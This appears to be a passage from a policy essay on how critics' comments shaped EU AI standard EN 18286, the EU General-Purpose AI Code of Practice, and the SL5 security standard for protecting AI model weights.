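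The European Commission had seven officials registered with JTC 21 as observers. They have no vote and do not draft the standards, but they explain the law and review drafts. Their criticism carries unusual weight because the Commission later decides whether to cite the finished text. When the Commission reviewed the working draft on cybersecurity in late 2025 and listed the improvements needed before citation, the drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite. A national body with the same objections would have had to win over other countries.

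### The October 2025 decision

By autumn 2025 the AI standards were far behind schedule. At the Copenhagen meeting, Commission representatives blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all the committees, had already met on 14–16 October and adopted what they called exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

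One measure was to ask JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the texts for information and final comments. The other allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a standard without a formal vote if the enquiry was positive. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the committee would then deal with the enquiry comments in the next version, which it would start preparing immediately after publication.

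The first measure reduces the number of people who write a draft but still allows criticism before the enquiry ends. The second affects critics more. In the invented vote, E's comment about incident reporting would wait for the next version even if everyone agreed with it.

A national body that likes most of a draft might ordinarily vote in favour and attach a list of faults, trusting the working group to fix them. Under the faster procedure, a vote in favour helps publish the draft with those faults, so a body that cares about one of them may do better to vote against the whole draft. If several bodies do this, an enquiry could fail over problems that one comment resolution meeting would have solved.

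Some experts in the working groups raised concerns about the decisions. According to ETUC's November newsletter, the chair of JTC 21 responded with an implementation plan that took the concerns into account. The newsletter does not describe the concerns or the plan. CEN and CENELEC called the change temporary and said they had consulted "institutional partners" and the organisations that represent groups such as consumers and workers.

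### What happened to EN 18286

The working group agreed unanimously on the draft of EN 18286 on 14 October 2025, the first day of the technical boards' meeting. This meant that its experts were ready to send the text out for criticism, but the national bodies had not yet given their views.

CEN and CENELEC's announcements of the standard's approval and publication don't give the result of the enquiry vote, the number of comments, or how the comments were handled. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the national bodies sent mostly spelling corrections or mostly substantive objections, and the Slovenian group can't find out whether anyone discussed its annex.

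The best evidence about the procedure is CEN's catalogue entry, which records the "Closure of Vote" for formal approval on 11 June 2026, twenty weeks after the enquiry closed. This fits CEN-CENELEC's account of an approval in June and strongly suggests that CEN and CENELEC held the formal vote instead of using the shortcut.

The text also changed after the enquiry. The scope of the enquiry draft covered a quality management system for "organizations that provide AI systems". The catalogue description of the approved standard adds that it is primarily for organisations placing high-risk AI systems on the market or putting them into service, and that it is not specific to any sector. In the French title, the term for the AI Act changed from *loi* (law) to *règlement*, the proper name for an EU regulation.

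A national body may have complained that the original scope was wider than Article 17, which applies only to high-risk systems. But JTC 21 had already approved similar wording, without the reference to high risk, for another of its standards in 2025, so the working group may just have been making its documents consistent. As with NIST's misuse guidance, we can tell from the new wording that the text was revised, but not who asked for the change.

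Sources give different dates for the standard, mostly because they refer to different events. The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, says CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, which may refer to a later administrative step. The British standards body published its edition on 23 July, and CEN-CENELEC announced publication a week later. CEN's catalogue gives 4 August.

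The presumption of conformity depends on the standard's citation in the Official Journal, so the citation date is the one with legal consequences. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission cited EN 18286 through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, and the standard became applicable on 14 October 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* gives 19 October, which is the day the Commission announced the citation.

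Some announcements claimed a legal benefit that the standard did not yet provide. *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), a July press release from BSI, the British standards body, described the standard as providing a presumption of conformity. A company that relied on this in August would have had a published standard but not yet that presumption.

### Whether the time saved was worth having

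The strongest reason to finish the standard quickly is that companies without one have to interpret the Act for themselves. Two providers of hiring software might read Article 17 differently, spend a year building their procedures, and find out which reading was right only when an inspector checks them. Large companies can pay lawyers to reduce this uncertainty, so the delay probably harms small ones more. A standard with a few known faults could be better for them than no standard. The Commission may also write its own "common specifications" if standards are late or inadequate, and critics would not necessarily have more influence over those.

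However, a published standard is harder to correct than a draft. Once a provider has written its procedures, trained its staff and perhaps paid an auditor, it has a reason to resist changes. A fault also does more damage after citation, because a provider could then follow an incident-reporting clause that was too narrow and still benefit from the presumption of conformity. A correction in the next version might arrive two years later, after the incidents the provider should have reported.

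The Commission's review before citation provides some protection, because the Commission can refuse to cite a standard that falls short of the Act. It told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it would use its own experts for this review. But the review checks the text against the law and the Commission's request to the standards bodies, so a standard could pass even if the committee had ignored a sensible comment, such as a request for clearer instructions to small firms.

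EN 18286 is evidence that the formal vote need not cause much delay. When the enquiry opened, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) gave 31 January 2027 as the planned publication date. The standard came out about six months before that, apparently with the formal vote included, and the Commission cited it within the technical boards' target period. This was an unusually easy case because the working group had been unanimous. A draft that divides the working group might take much longer.

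In July 2026 the EU also postponed the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in products covered by separate EU safety laws. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that this was to allow time for the standards and other support. EN 18286 took legal effect more than thirteen months before the first of these dates. The technical boards could not have counted on the postponement in October 2025, when the Commission had yet to propose it. But the delay weakens the argument for skipping formal votes now, because most of the remaining drafts could still be voted on and leave companies some time to prepare.

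### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory, the group that called AI standard-setting "heavily unbalanced", filed its complaint against the Commission with the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, ensure consultants declared their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. It proposed rules similar to those for the Commission's own expert groups.

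The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025 and put 13 questions to the Commission. Her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, cites a 2024 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that harmonised standards "form part of EU law". She also noted that JTC 21 would have to make broad choices about protecting fundamental rights as well as technical choices. The Commission had told the complainant that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how, and she found this hard to reconcile with the case law.

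In its February 2026 reply, the Commission accepted a central role before, during and after the drafting. CEN and CENELEC must report to it every six months, including on how they have helped small firms and civil society take part. But the Commission maintained that standardisation is a private, consensus-based activity, and that it may not interfere with the technical content as long as the standards follow the proper procedure and comply with the law.

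The Ombudsman wrote in April 2026 that the reply had clarified how the Commission monitored the work and how it tried to include different groups. Public access to agendas, minutes and the list of participants was still unresolved. The Court had found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished standards, but had not decided whether the same applied to documents from the drafting process. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman asked for her staff to meet the Commission's before 16 June. The formal vote on EN 18286 closed five days before that deadline.

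On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to take steps to make the standards bodies' work on AI more transparent, as the title of *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) indicates. She cannot force the Commission to comply. By then EN 18286 had been in legal effect for six weeks, so any improvement would come too late for people who had wanted to follow the enquiry on that standard.

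The Commission had earlier given data protection and copyright as reasons for not sharing minutes with the public. Both are real constraints, but they do not explain the lack of basic figures. CEN and CENELEC could publish the number of comments from each country, the number accepted and a short reason for each major rejection. They could do this without naming experts or reproducing the text of a standard. Publishing this information would also help readers assess the complaint about large companies, because they could see whether the committee treated comments from ANEC or ETUC differently from those that industry supported.

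### The risk management standard

The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, had a slower start. Providers would use it to identify and reduce the harm their AI systems might cause, so it leaves more room for disagreement than a standard about procedures and records. In late 2025, when EN 18286 was already in its enquiry, the same working group was still going through more than 400 "reconsideration requests" about the risk management text. To save time, the group set aside some contributions on a catalogue of risks and planned to return to them as a separate project in 2026.

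The risk management draft reached enquiry in May 2026, about seven months after EN 18286. Under the October 2025 decision, if the enquiry is positive, CEN and CENELEC could either hold a formal vote on a revised text, as they appear to have done for EN 18286, or publish the draft and leave the comments for the next version. Skipping the vote would be riskier for this draft, because a working group that received hundreds of requests to reconsider its text has less reason to assume that the remaining objections are minor.

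## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: three drafts and their critics

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Most providers must document their models, and all must have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training took more than 10^25 computing operations. These duties applied from August 2025, a year after the Act came into force. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis of the first draft, explains that standards bodies could not have written standards that quickly, so legislators provided for a Code of Practice to serve until standards exist.

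Companies can sign the Code to show how they comply with the AI Act, although following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. According to CSIS, the Commission's AI Office first leaned towards drafting the Code in private and opened the process after public and political pressure.

### Thirteen drafters

The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to write the text as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should govern it. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist, chaired the technical group. Markus Anderljung, a co-author of the essay on standards by O'Keefe and colleagues, was a vice-chair of the governance group.

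In each round the chairs published a draft, met the working groups online, held a workshop for model providers and collected written comments. Only participants admitted by the AI Office could comment. They had no vote, unlike the national bodies that decide on a European standard.

| Text | Published | Comments due | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 22 measures |
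| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 21 commitments |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 18 commitments |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | none | 12 commitments |

The chairs merged several commitments, so the smaller number does not necessarily mean weaker commitments. But they also dropped the "key performance indicators", which were meant to show whether a company had carried out a measure. In the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they told participants not to expect any in the final version.

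### What the participation figures count

The Commission, the chairs and outside observers give several figures for participation, and not all of them count the same thing. The AI Office held an opening consultation from 30 July to 18 September 2024, before there was a draft. The chairs reported nearly 430 submissions to this consultation in the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) and gave the exact number, 427, in its *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The "over 400 contributions" in the CSIS analysis are the same submissions.

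About 1,000 people and organisations joined the plenary, which first met on 30 September. CSIS reports that more than two-thirds of those attending were individual experts and academics, and 4 per cent were model providers.

The first draft drew 354 written submissions. Each organisation could send only one, however many people it had in the working groups, so the total doesn't measure how many of the thousand participants had comments.

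CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reproduces a July 2025 message in which the AI Office thanked more than 1,400 "stakeholders" for over 1,600 responses across the three drafts. The first draft drew only 354, so the total is unlikely to represent one response per participant per draft. The AI Office probably split its survey into several forms and counted each form as a response. For the second draft, it holds 229 general feedback forms and 150 for the working group on risk assessment. For the third, it holds 158 and 107. Together with the first draft's 354, these make 998, which leaves about 600 for the other working groups' forms. An organisation active in all four groups could therefore have sent many forms.

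The AI Office did not explain how 1,000 participants became 1,400. People may have joined later or replaced colleagues. Adding the 427 consultation submissions to the original 1,000 also gives about 1,400, but this would count many organisations twice. It is safer to treat 1,400 as the number of people involved at some point than as the number who read and criticised a draft.

### How thirteen people could read the comments

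COMMUNIA, an association that defends the public domain, included the survey form for the first draft in its response, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). For each measure, respondents chose one of four ratings, from removing it entirely to "close to where it needs to be". They could also explain the rating, suggest improvements and propose a performance indicator, with up to 2,000 characters for each. The AI Office told respondents to repeat any attached material in the main text boxes so that the relevant chairs would engage with it.

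At half an hour each, reading the 354 submissions and noting their main points would take one person 177 hours, or more than four working weeks. The second draft came out three weeks after the deadline. Thirteen people could split the work at less than 14 hours each, but then nobody would have read everything. Half an hour may also be too little for a form with several boxes for every measure and sub-measure.

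The ratings make the job easier because software can count them. If 200 respondents want to delete a measure, the chairs can learn that without reading the comments. Ratings are less useful for an objection that depends on a fact few people know. COMMUNIA, for example, objected to a measure that encouraged companies not to collect data from websites on the Commission's Counterfeit and Piracy Watch List. It pointed out that the Commission compiles the list from stakeholders' reports and does not find that the sites have broken the law. A chair has to read that argument to see its force, which doesn't depend on how many respondents made it.

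The chairs also used polls in the working group meetings and presented summaries of the discussions to the plenary, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). Insiders told the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that the outside consultants supporting the AI Office also reviewed or summarised written comments. If so, the drafters may have received some objections as consultants' summaries.

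The chairs then decided what to change, but their decisions were provisional. In the second draft they warned that a suggestion included there might not appear in the final Code. Where they had left something unchanged, they wrote, "we simply may not have addressed these aspects yet". A critic whose point was missing from the second draft therefore could not tell whether the chairs had rejected it or had not yet got to it.

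The public could read the drafts and the chairs' general explanations of them. Survey responses were confidential unless the sender published them, as COMMUNIA did. The chairs did not publish a list of the comments and their replies to them, so most critics had to read the next draft to find out what had happened to their objections. In December 2025, a researcher asked the Commission for the feedback forms, the participant lists and other records. The Commission took about two months to offer to narrow the request to 15 documents, and has since sent the researcher several sets of attachments.

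### External evaluation, from draft to draft

In an external evaluation, people who do not work for the developer test its model or examine its evidence. Under Measure 17 of the chairs' first draft, companies would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". The draft named the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators" as possible testers. After release, companies would "enable meaningful independent testing", for example by giving researchers access and promising not to retaliate against them. The chairs did not define an appropriate evaluator, but asked participants to help do so and to say when an outside assessment before release would be unnecessary or counterproductive.

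The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* noted that the AI Act did not yet provide for external audits. The Act's Recital 114, part of its explanatory introduction, mentions internal or independent external testing. Industry lobbyists took this to mean that companies could choose between the two, and argued that the Code should encourage external assessment without requiring it. They added that there were few expert assessors and no settled way to validate an external test.

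In the second draft, the chairs changed the heading from "Independent expert systemic risk and mitigation assessments" to "External risk assessment". They also seem to have let companies avoid such assessments fairly easily. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, complained that the third draft had much weaker safeguards than the first, but welcomed changes since the second that "make it harder for providers to self-exclude" from external assessment.

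LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary for lawyers, reported that the third draft narrowed third-party evaluations and included a grace period until November 2025. Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally* recorded that some technology industry bodies still called the external assessments "burdensome". Civil society groups thought the assessments would cover too little. Their joint letter on the website of CDT (2025), a digital rights organisation, objected that assessors would look only at risks the provider itself had identified.

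These readings are compatible, since a company might find it harder to avoid an outside assessor while the assessor had less to examine. For example, if the company decided that its model posed no foreseeable risk of large-scale discrimination, the assessor might check its biological and cyber risks thoroughly but never test for discrimination.

Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, supported mandatory outside assessment before release, which they called arguably the most contentious measure in the process. They argued that testers of general-purpose models have great discretion over their methods, so a company that tests its own model can choose methods that favour it. EU law already requires outside assessment of syringes and boilers. They also thought the measure would help small European firms, which build products on these models and lack the bargaining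 power to demand evidence from the developers. Because assessors are scarce, they proposed exempting a company only if it had searched for four weeks and found nobody qualified.

The final Code contains a very similar requirement. Companies must have qualified independent evaluators test the model in addition to their own staff, unless the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process, or the company has searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, the company must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

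This is probably the clearest sign in the Code that the chairs took up a suggestion, though somebody else may have proposed the same search confidentially. It is also unclear who persuaded them to make self-exclusion harder in the third draft. Industry and its critics both publicly argued about the measure, and the final text gives each side part of what it wanted.

The final duty is more precise than the first draft's requirement of "sufficient" testing, and it is easier to tell when a company has broken it. However, the company still writes the terms of the public call. If it offers low pay and three days with the model, it could truthfully report that no qualified evaluator came forward.

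### The dispute over privileged access

Model providers had dedicated workshops with the chairs, which other participants did not. On its March 2025 web page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission called providers the Code's "main addressees" and said they were invited to these workshops in addition to the plenary. CSIS had predicted in November 2024 that the most relevant exchanges would probably take place in the workshops.

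*Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the campaign group LobbyControl, drew on leaked lobbying papers and interviews with insiders, many of them anonymous. The two groups found that fifteen US companies made up nearly half of those reportedly invited to the workshops. About 350 other organisations could not attend. In the general meetings, participants submitted questions beforehand on a website and voted for their favourites, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation, said that people could respond to speakers only with emojis.

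The Commission describes the same meetings more generously, saying that participants could give verbal feedback and question the chairs. Both accounts may be accurate. Participants could apply for speaking slots, and those who did not get one may have been able to respond only with emojis. But the deadline for applying sometimes fell before the AI Office had shared the document under discussion.

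Minutes of the provider workshops would have reduced the disadvantage. The Commission promised in December 2024 to share them with everyone in the plenary, but according to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources, participants had not received them by the following April. The Commission does hold minutes of five workshops, so the complaint is that it did not share them.

Civil society groups had long asked for a workshop of their own. The European Commission announced in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) that the chairs planned extra workshops for these groups and for companies that build on other firms' models. Van der Geest said organisers told attendees at the civil society workshop that only minor changes were still possible.

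Unequal access is easier to show than its effect on the text. The best evidence of an effect concerns "large-scale, illegal discrimination", which the second draft included among the systemic risks that companies had to assess. Google and Microsoft both asked, in identical wording, for this assessment to become optional. In the third draft, the chairs moved the risk to a list of others for "potential consideration". They also softened several copyright measures that the companies had attacked. For example, a duty to carry out due diligence on other people's datasets became a duty to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information".

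The companies therefore got what they asked for, but the workshops may not have been the reason. Google and Microsoft had also sent these papers to member states' governments, which had their own meetings with the chairs. The chairs may also have found the legal argument convincing. The AI Act defines systemic risk as specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler systems can discriminate. Several members of the European Parliament rejected that kind of reading. In a letter reported in ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025), they accused the drafters of "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" what the legislators had agreed.

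Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied that anyone had received "structural favouring" and said all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of the provider workshops. A better defence would have been that providers have to carry out the measures and know which ones are practicable. Providers were also a small minority in the plenary, and Google had complained to the Commission about being heavily outnumbered. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain described the arrangement as a possible compromise, in which civil society got a place that the Act did not require and providers got direct access.

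The chairs do not appear to have replied publicly to the investigation. In their statements accompanying the first two drafts, they had said they were trying to make the process as transparent and accessible as possible, and that the AI Office had selected them partly for their independence. Corporate Europe Observatory's evidence does not show that any chair had a financial interest in the outcome. Its allegation about conflicts of interest concerned the consultants and became the subject of a separate complaint to the European Ombudsman, as Kroet (2025) reported in June in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*.

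Other critics found the Code too strict. The *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper written after the second draft, described the working groups as "led by members of civil society" and warned of overly prescriptive and possibly dangerous rules. The US government's mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code.

### After the third draft

The last formal round of comments closed on 30 March 2025, and the chairs were due to finish by 2 May but took until July. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* attributes the delay to the volume of criticism and says that consultations with providers followed. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made the more serious accusation, in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, that the Commission had held bilateral meetings with a few leading US companies and given them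 exclusive access to the latest text.

If that is right, it gave companies a greater advantage than the workshops did. In the earlier rounds, everyone in the plenary could criticise the same draft. A company that alone sees a later draft can object to a sentence its opponents do not know exists. Nemitz is a former Commission director and Oueslati had followed the Code closely, so they were well placed to hear of such meetings. But both were campaigning for a stricter Code, and their article includes no documents that would let a reader check the claim.

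The companies' strongest leverage was the threat not to sign. Meta announced in February 2025, months before the final text, that it would not sign. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures, and expected the Commission to concede enough to get them. NIST is in a similar position with its voluntary guidance. Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission was underestimating its power, because it could adopt the Code as the official way of assessing compliance even if no company signed.

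Critics could also threaten to leave, but their threat was weaker. Reporters Without Borders left the process in protest at what it called "the exorbitant weight of industry" (De La Feld, 2025, *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*). Others stayed because they feared the text would get worse without them, even though their presence might make it look more legitimate.

That worry is reasonable, since the Commission wrote on its website that each draft "reflects the views of stakeholders", a group that at the time included both Reporters Without Borders and Meta. The thirteen chairs and vice-chairs signed the opening statements of the first two drafts, and the Commission presents the final Code as three "separately authored" chapters. But when the secretary general of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of individual participants, she did not get one, so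 she wrote down the names she saw on screen during meetings and looked them up afterwards.

### Participants who got much of what they wanted

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by several large technology companies, took part in all four working groups and sent written comments on more than one draft. Its *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* says that the final Code includes most of the Partnership's recommendations, and praises the drafters' efforts to respond to feedback in each round. It mentions a wider range of systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and the requirement for external evaluation of some models. The Partnership still wanted more detail on external evaluation and stronger legal protection for evaluators.

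As with the AI Alliance's similar claim about NIST, the match does not show that the advice caused the change. Many groups, including the members of Parliament who had criticised the third draft, had asked for fundamental rights to return to the Code. One of those members, Brando Benifei, said after publication that they had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, and that model providers had "obtained important concessions" too, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

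WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, also participated but was less happy with the result. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, it found the final version more balanced than the drafts but thought that private interests had still come before civil society's requests. These reactions are some evidence that the chairs moved back towards their critics between March and July. They are also evidence against the simplest version of the access complaint, that only the companies could change the text.

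### Whether anyone has measured the influence

No study seems to have measured which submissions changed the Code. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes that industry participation shaped the Code "to a significant extent", but it cites Nemitz and Oueslati's article among its sources for this claim, so it does not independently confirm their account.

A researcher could apply the method that Yackee and Yackee used for US regulations to the Code's drafts. The form for the first draft suits this method because it includes a rating for every measure. For example, if 300 respondents rated external evaluation, and the chairs weakened it as 30 providers among them wanted but most of the others did not, that would be a sign of disproportionate influence by the providers.

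Even a complete set of forms would leave out some of the most important lobbying. Google and Microsoft made their request about discrimination in papers for national governments, and the meetings that Nemitz and Oueslati described took place after the last survey closed. A study based only on the forms would probably underestimate the influence of the companies that had the most other ways to lobby.

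## The SL5 security standard: expert working groups and published open questions

NIST, the European standards bodies and the chairs of the EU Code each published a draft and then collected objections. The group behind the SL5 standard consulted invited experts before publishing anything, then released a list of questions it could not settle.

SL5, or Security Level 5, is a term from a 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights from theft. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, says that RAND mapped 38 ways to attack an AI company and set out five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the one below. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at roughly level 3, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees but not a state. Level 5 is meant to stop the most capable states, though the claim is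 only that its defences could plausibly work.

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They are most concerned about attacks on a company that is close to automating its own AI research, because a rival state would have strong reasons to steal its models or sabotage its work. They posted version 0.1, dated March 2026, to a public repository of research papers in May.

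The standard is voluntary. It is an overlay, meaning that it reproduces security controls from an existing NIST catalogue and adds guidance and settings under each. The web edition, the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), has 43 controls. This format lets critics see at once which sentences are new. Version 0.1 covers only what a company must plan years ahead, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so.

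### The two tracks and the "stress-testing"

The SL5 Task Force began in March 2025 as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit. Its executive track includes decision-makers from AI companies, data-centre operators, chip suppliers and government, who gave strategic direction and pointed out obstacles. Its technical track consists of security researchers and engineers in five working groups on machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel.

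Thiergart and colleagues put the technical track at 100 people. The Institute for Security and Technology gives about 50 for both tracks together, which is probably an older count. Neither says how the task force chose its members or how many came from each company, so it is hard to tell whose experience the groups lacked.

The task force also advises AI companies, according to *Lisa Thiergart*, the Foresight Institute's profile of the lead author. This work helps the authors learn what is practical, but it also gives them a reason to avoid requirements that the companies would refuse. Version 0.1 does not look especially lenient, though. It would require a company to develop its most sensitive models on a network with no internet connection, which many researchers would dislike.

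According to the standard's acknowledgements, the technical track "developed and stress-tested" the controls. The standard does not describe the method, list the attacks tried, or record any controls that failed and had to change. Much of the stress-testing was probably discussion, because some of the equipment does not exist yet. The standard notes that the AI chips on sale lack some of the security features it calls for. *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a recruitment page from the research training programme MATS, lists physical testing and methods for red-teaming at this level among the work for new recruits.

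The people who tested the controls belonged to the same track that wrote them. An engineer who proposed a rule about visitors may not be the best person to find a way round it. Members of the other working groups may have looked for ways round the controls, but version 0.1 does not indicate whether they did.

Describing an attack that worked on paper could help a real attacker, but the authors could state how many attacks the groups tried and which controls they changed as a result, without describing them. At the moment, readers can learn from "stress-tested" only that the authors think the groups looked for faults.

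### What the authors say they do not know

Version 0.1 has three main open questions and a longer list in an appendix. The authors attribute their uncertainty to disagreement among experts and to limited access to information.

One main question is whether a private company can vet its staff well enough. The authors sort jobs into five levels of sensitivity, with deeper checks and closer monitoring at the higher levels. They call this the strongest feasible private substitute for government security clearance, but doubt it is enough against the attacker they describe. A company can't search intelligence files, for example, and might need a classified contract, an arrangement for sharing information with the government, or a new law. The authors also require two people to approve the most critical operations, so that a spy could not carry them out alone.

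Some of the researchers who introduced the security levels have since proposed a national "sprint" towards SL5, in an essay published by IFP, a US think tank. The appendix lists practical questions that would remain even with government help, such as how to find equivalent checks for people who are not US citizens, and whether a company can monitor its staff closely enough in California and Illinois, where privacy laws restrict such monitoring.

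Another open question is how to screen for adversarial content, which is text, code or other data designed to corrupt a model that trains on it or reads it. The standard requires companies to hold all outside data in an isolated area until it passes screening. But it acknowledges that the best available screening does not work reliably against sophisticated attackers, and that only a research breakthrough would fully solve the problem.

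Suppose a company wants to bring in a billion documents, and its detector wrongly flags one harmless document in a thousand. Its staff would have to review a million false alarms, which at a minute each would take about 16,700 hours, or a year's work for roughly eight people. The standard therefore lets companies review only a sample of what the detector flags and set the detector's sensitivity based on a risk assessment. A red-teamer would notice that a company with a sufficiently relaxed risk assessment could set its detector to flag almost nothing, let in nearly all the data, and still follow the letter of the rule.

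Thiergart and colleagues are at least open about the weakness. Unlike NIST, which put a general warning in a footnote to its misuse guidance, they put theirs in the guidance for the screening control itself, where anyone who copies the control is much more likely to see it.

The main question still open is whether anyone can secure a long-distance network connection between two protected sites against attack by a state. Of the open questions, this one most clearly affects a specific requirement.

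### The rule about links between sites

Thiergart and colleagues want a company to keep its most sensitive weights in "weight enclaves", which are isolated sections of a network that already has no outside connections. Each enclave must be at a single site and have no direct network connection to other enclaves. Hardware must limit how fast data can leave it, and the company has to use encrypted storage devices to move anything too large for that limit.

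The SL5 standard leaves the speed limit to each company. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, and the company wants a thief who secretly controls the outgoing connection to need at least a year to copy them. The limit is then 2 × 10^12 bytes divided by 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, or about 63 kilobytes per second. This is enough to send a lot of text, such as the model's answers to researchers' questions.

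It is far too slow for two sites to train one model together in the usual way, because they would have to keep exchanging updates. Each update can be about as large as the weights, so sending one would also take a year. A courier could deliver it in a day, and the authors mention daily courier exchanges as a speculative possibility, but many training methods need updates far more often. They acknowledge that their rule may make training across several sites infeasible.

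They therefore ask for evidence about the connection itself. If a security analysis showed that a long-distance link could withstand a state attacker, they might allow enclaves to exchange data directly and at high speed. The analysis would have to cover more than encryption, because the speed limit is meant to contain a theft after other defences have failed. For example, it would have to show that a thief who controlled a computer inside the enclave could not redirect the fast connection elsewhere.

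Testing would give stronger evidence against a link's design than for it. If ten skilled people attacked a link for a month and failed, their failure would be weak evidence about what 1,000 experts could do in several years. If the same ten people succeeded, that would be a very strong reason to reject the design.

They also ask for training methods that could work under the current rule. If engineers could compress each update to a hundredth of its size, sending it would take less than four days in the example above. The rule could then stay as it is and be much less of a burden. But the company would have to check that a thief could not compress the weights by a similar amount, since the speed limit protects the weights only if they are much larger than what normally leaves the enclave.

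When they pose the question, the authors discuss only the effect on training. But they also allow encrypted long-distance connections in the less sensitive part of the network, which carries research they want to protect. If a state could break into these connections, it could steal that research, and the authors would also need to reconsider allowing them.

### How this differs from a general request for comments

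NIST invited comments on any aspect of its drafts by a fixed date. Thiergart and colleagues also accept general feedback, by email and without a deadline, but they list the questions where critics are most likely to make a difference. A network engineer with a week to spare, for example, can work on the problem of links between sites. They also invite critics to prove them wrong more clearly than NIST did, writing that "evidence that changes our assessment may change the requirements".

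However, the authors choose the questions, and critics may think they chose the wrong ones. None of the three covers whether the whole design would cost too much or drive staff away. *Closing the AI Security Gap* does not discuss the standard, but it warns that companies will do nothing if proposals ignore what it is like to work under them. A critic could still submit either objection, but has less reason to expect an answer.

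The people with the best evidence may also be unable to submit it. What officials know about how well states can break into encrypted connections, or how often private vetting misses a spy, is probably classified. If an official privately persuaded the standard's drafters to change a rule, the public might never learn why.

The web edition may offer an easier way to comment than email. In a copy on a developer's computer, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) tell readers in *About* that they can use a feedback tool at the bottom of each control page. It is unconfirmed whether the task force's public site, sl5.org, has the same tool, so email is the only confirmed option. In the same copy, the SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* ends with the prompt "Was this section helpful?", which might collect opinions but not the evidence the authors need. Version 0.1 contains no promise to publish comments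 or reply to them.

### The trial and later work

The task force planned to build a prototype SL5 data centre with AI companies in 2026. MATS says Thiergart's team is already working on "mock SL5 datacenters". Simplify's *Security Level 5* calls the project MoAT and gives its size as 1–2 megawatts, far smaller than the data centres that train the most advanced models. This source is a job-board summary, so it is weak evidence.

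A mock data centre could test some of the standard's claims, particularly those about how people would work. The recruitment page mentions measuring how productive researchers are without an internet connection. The task force could decide beforehand that the design has failed if researchers complete a third fewer experiments each week. It could also time a company's switch to working under SL5 and compare the result with the six-month target.

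The trial can't show that the defences would stop a state, because states have little reason to spend $1 billion breaking into a building with nothing valuable in it. A small site may also avoid problems that a large one would have, such as finding enough vetted staff. MATS reports no results and does not name the companies involved.

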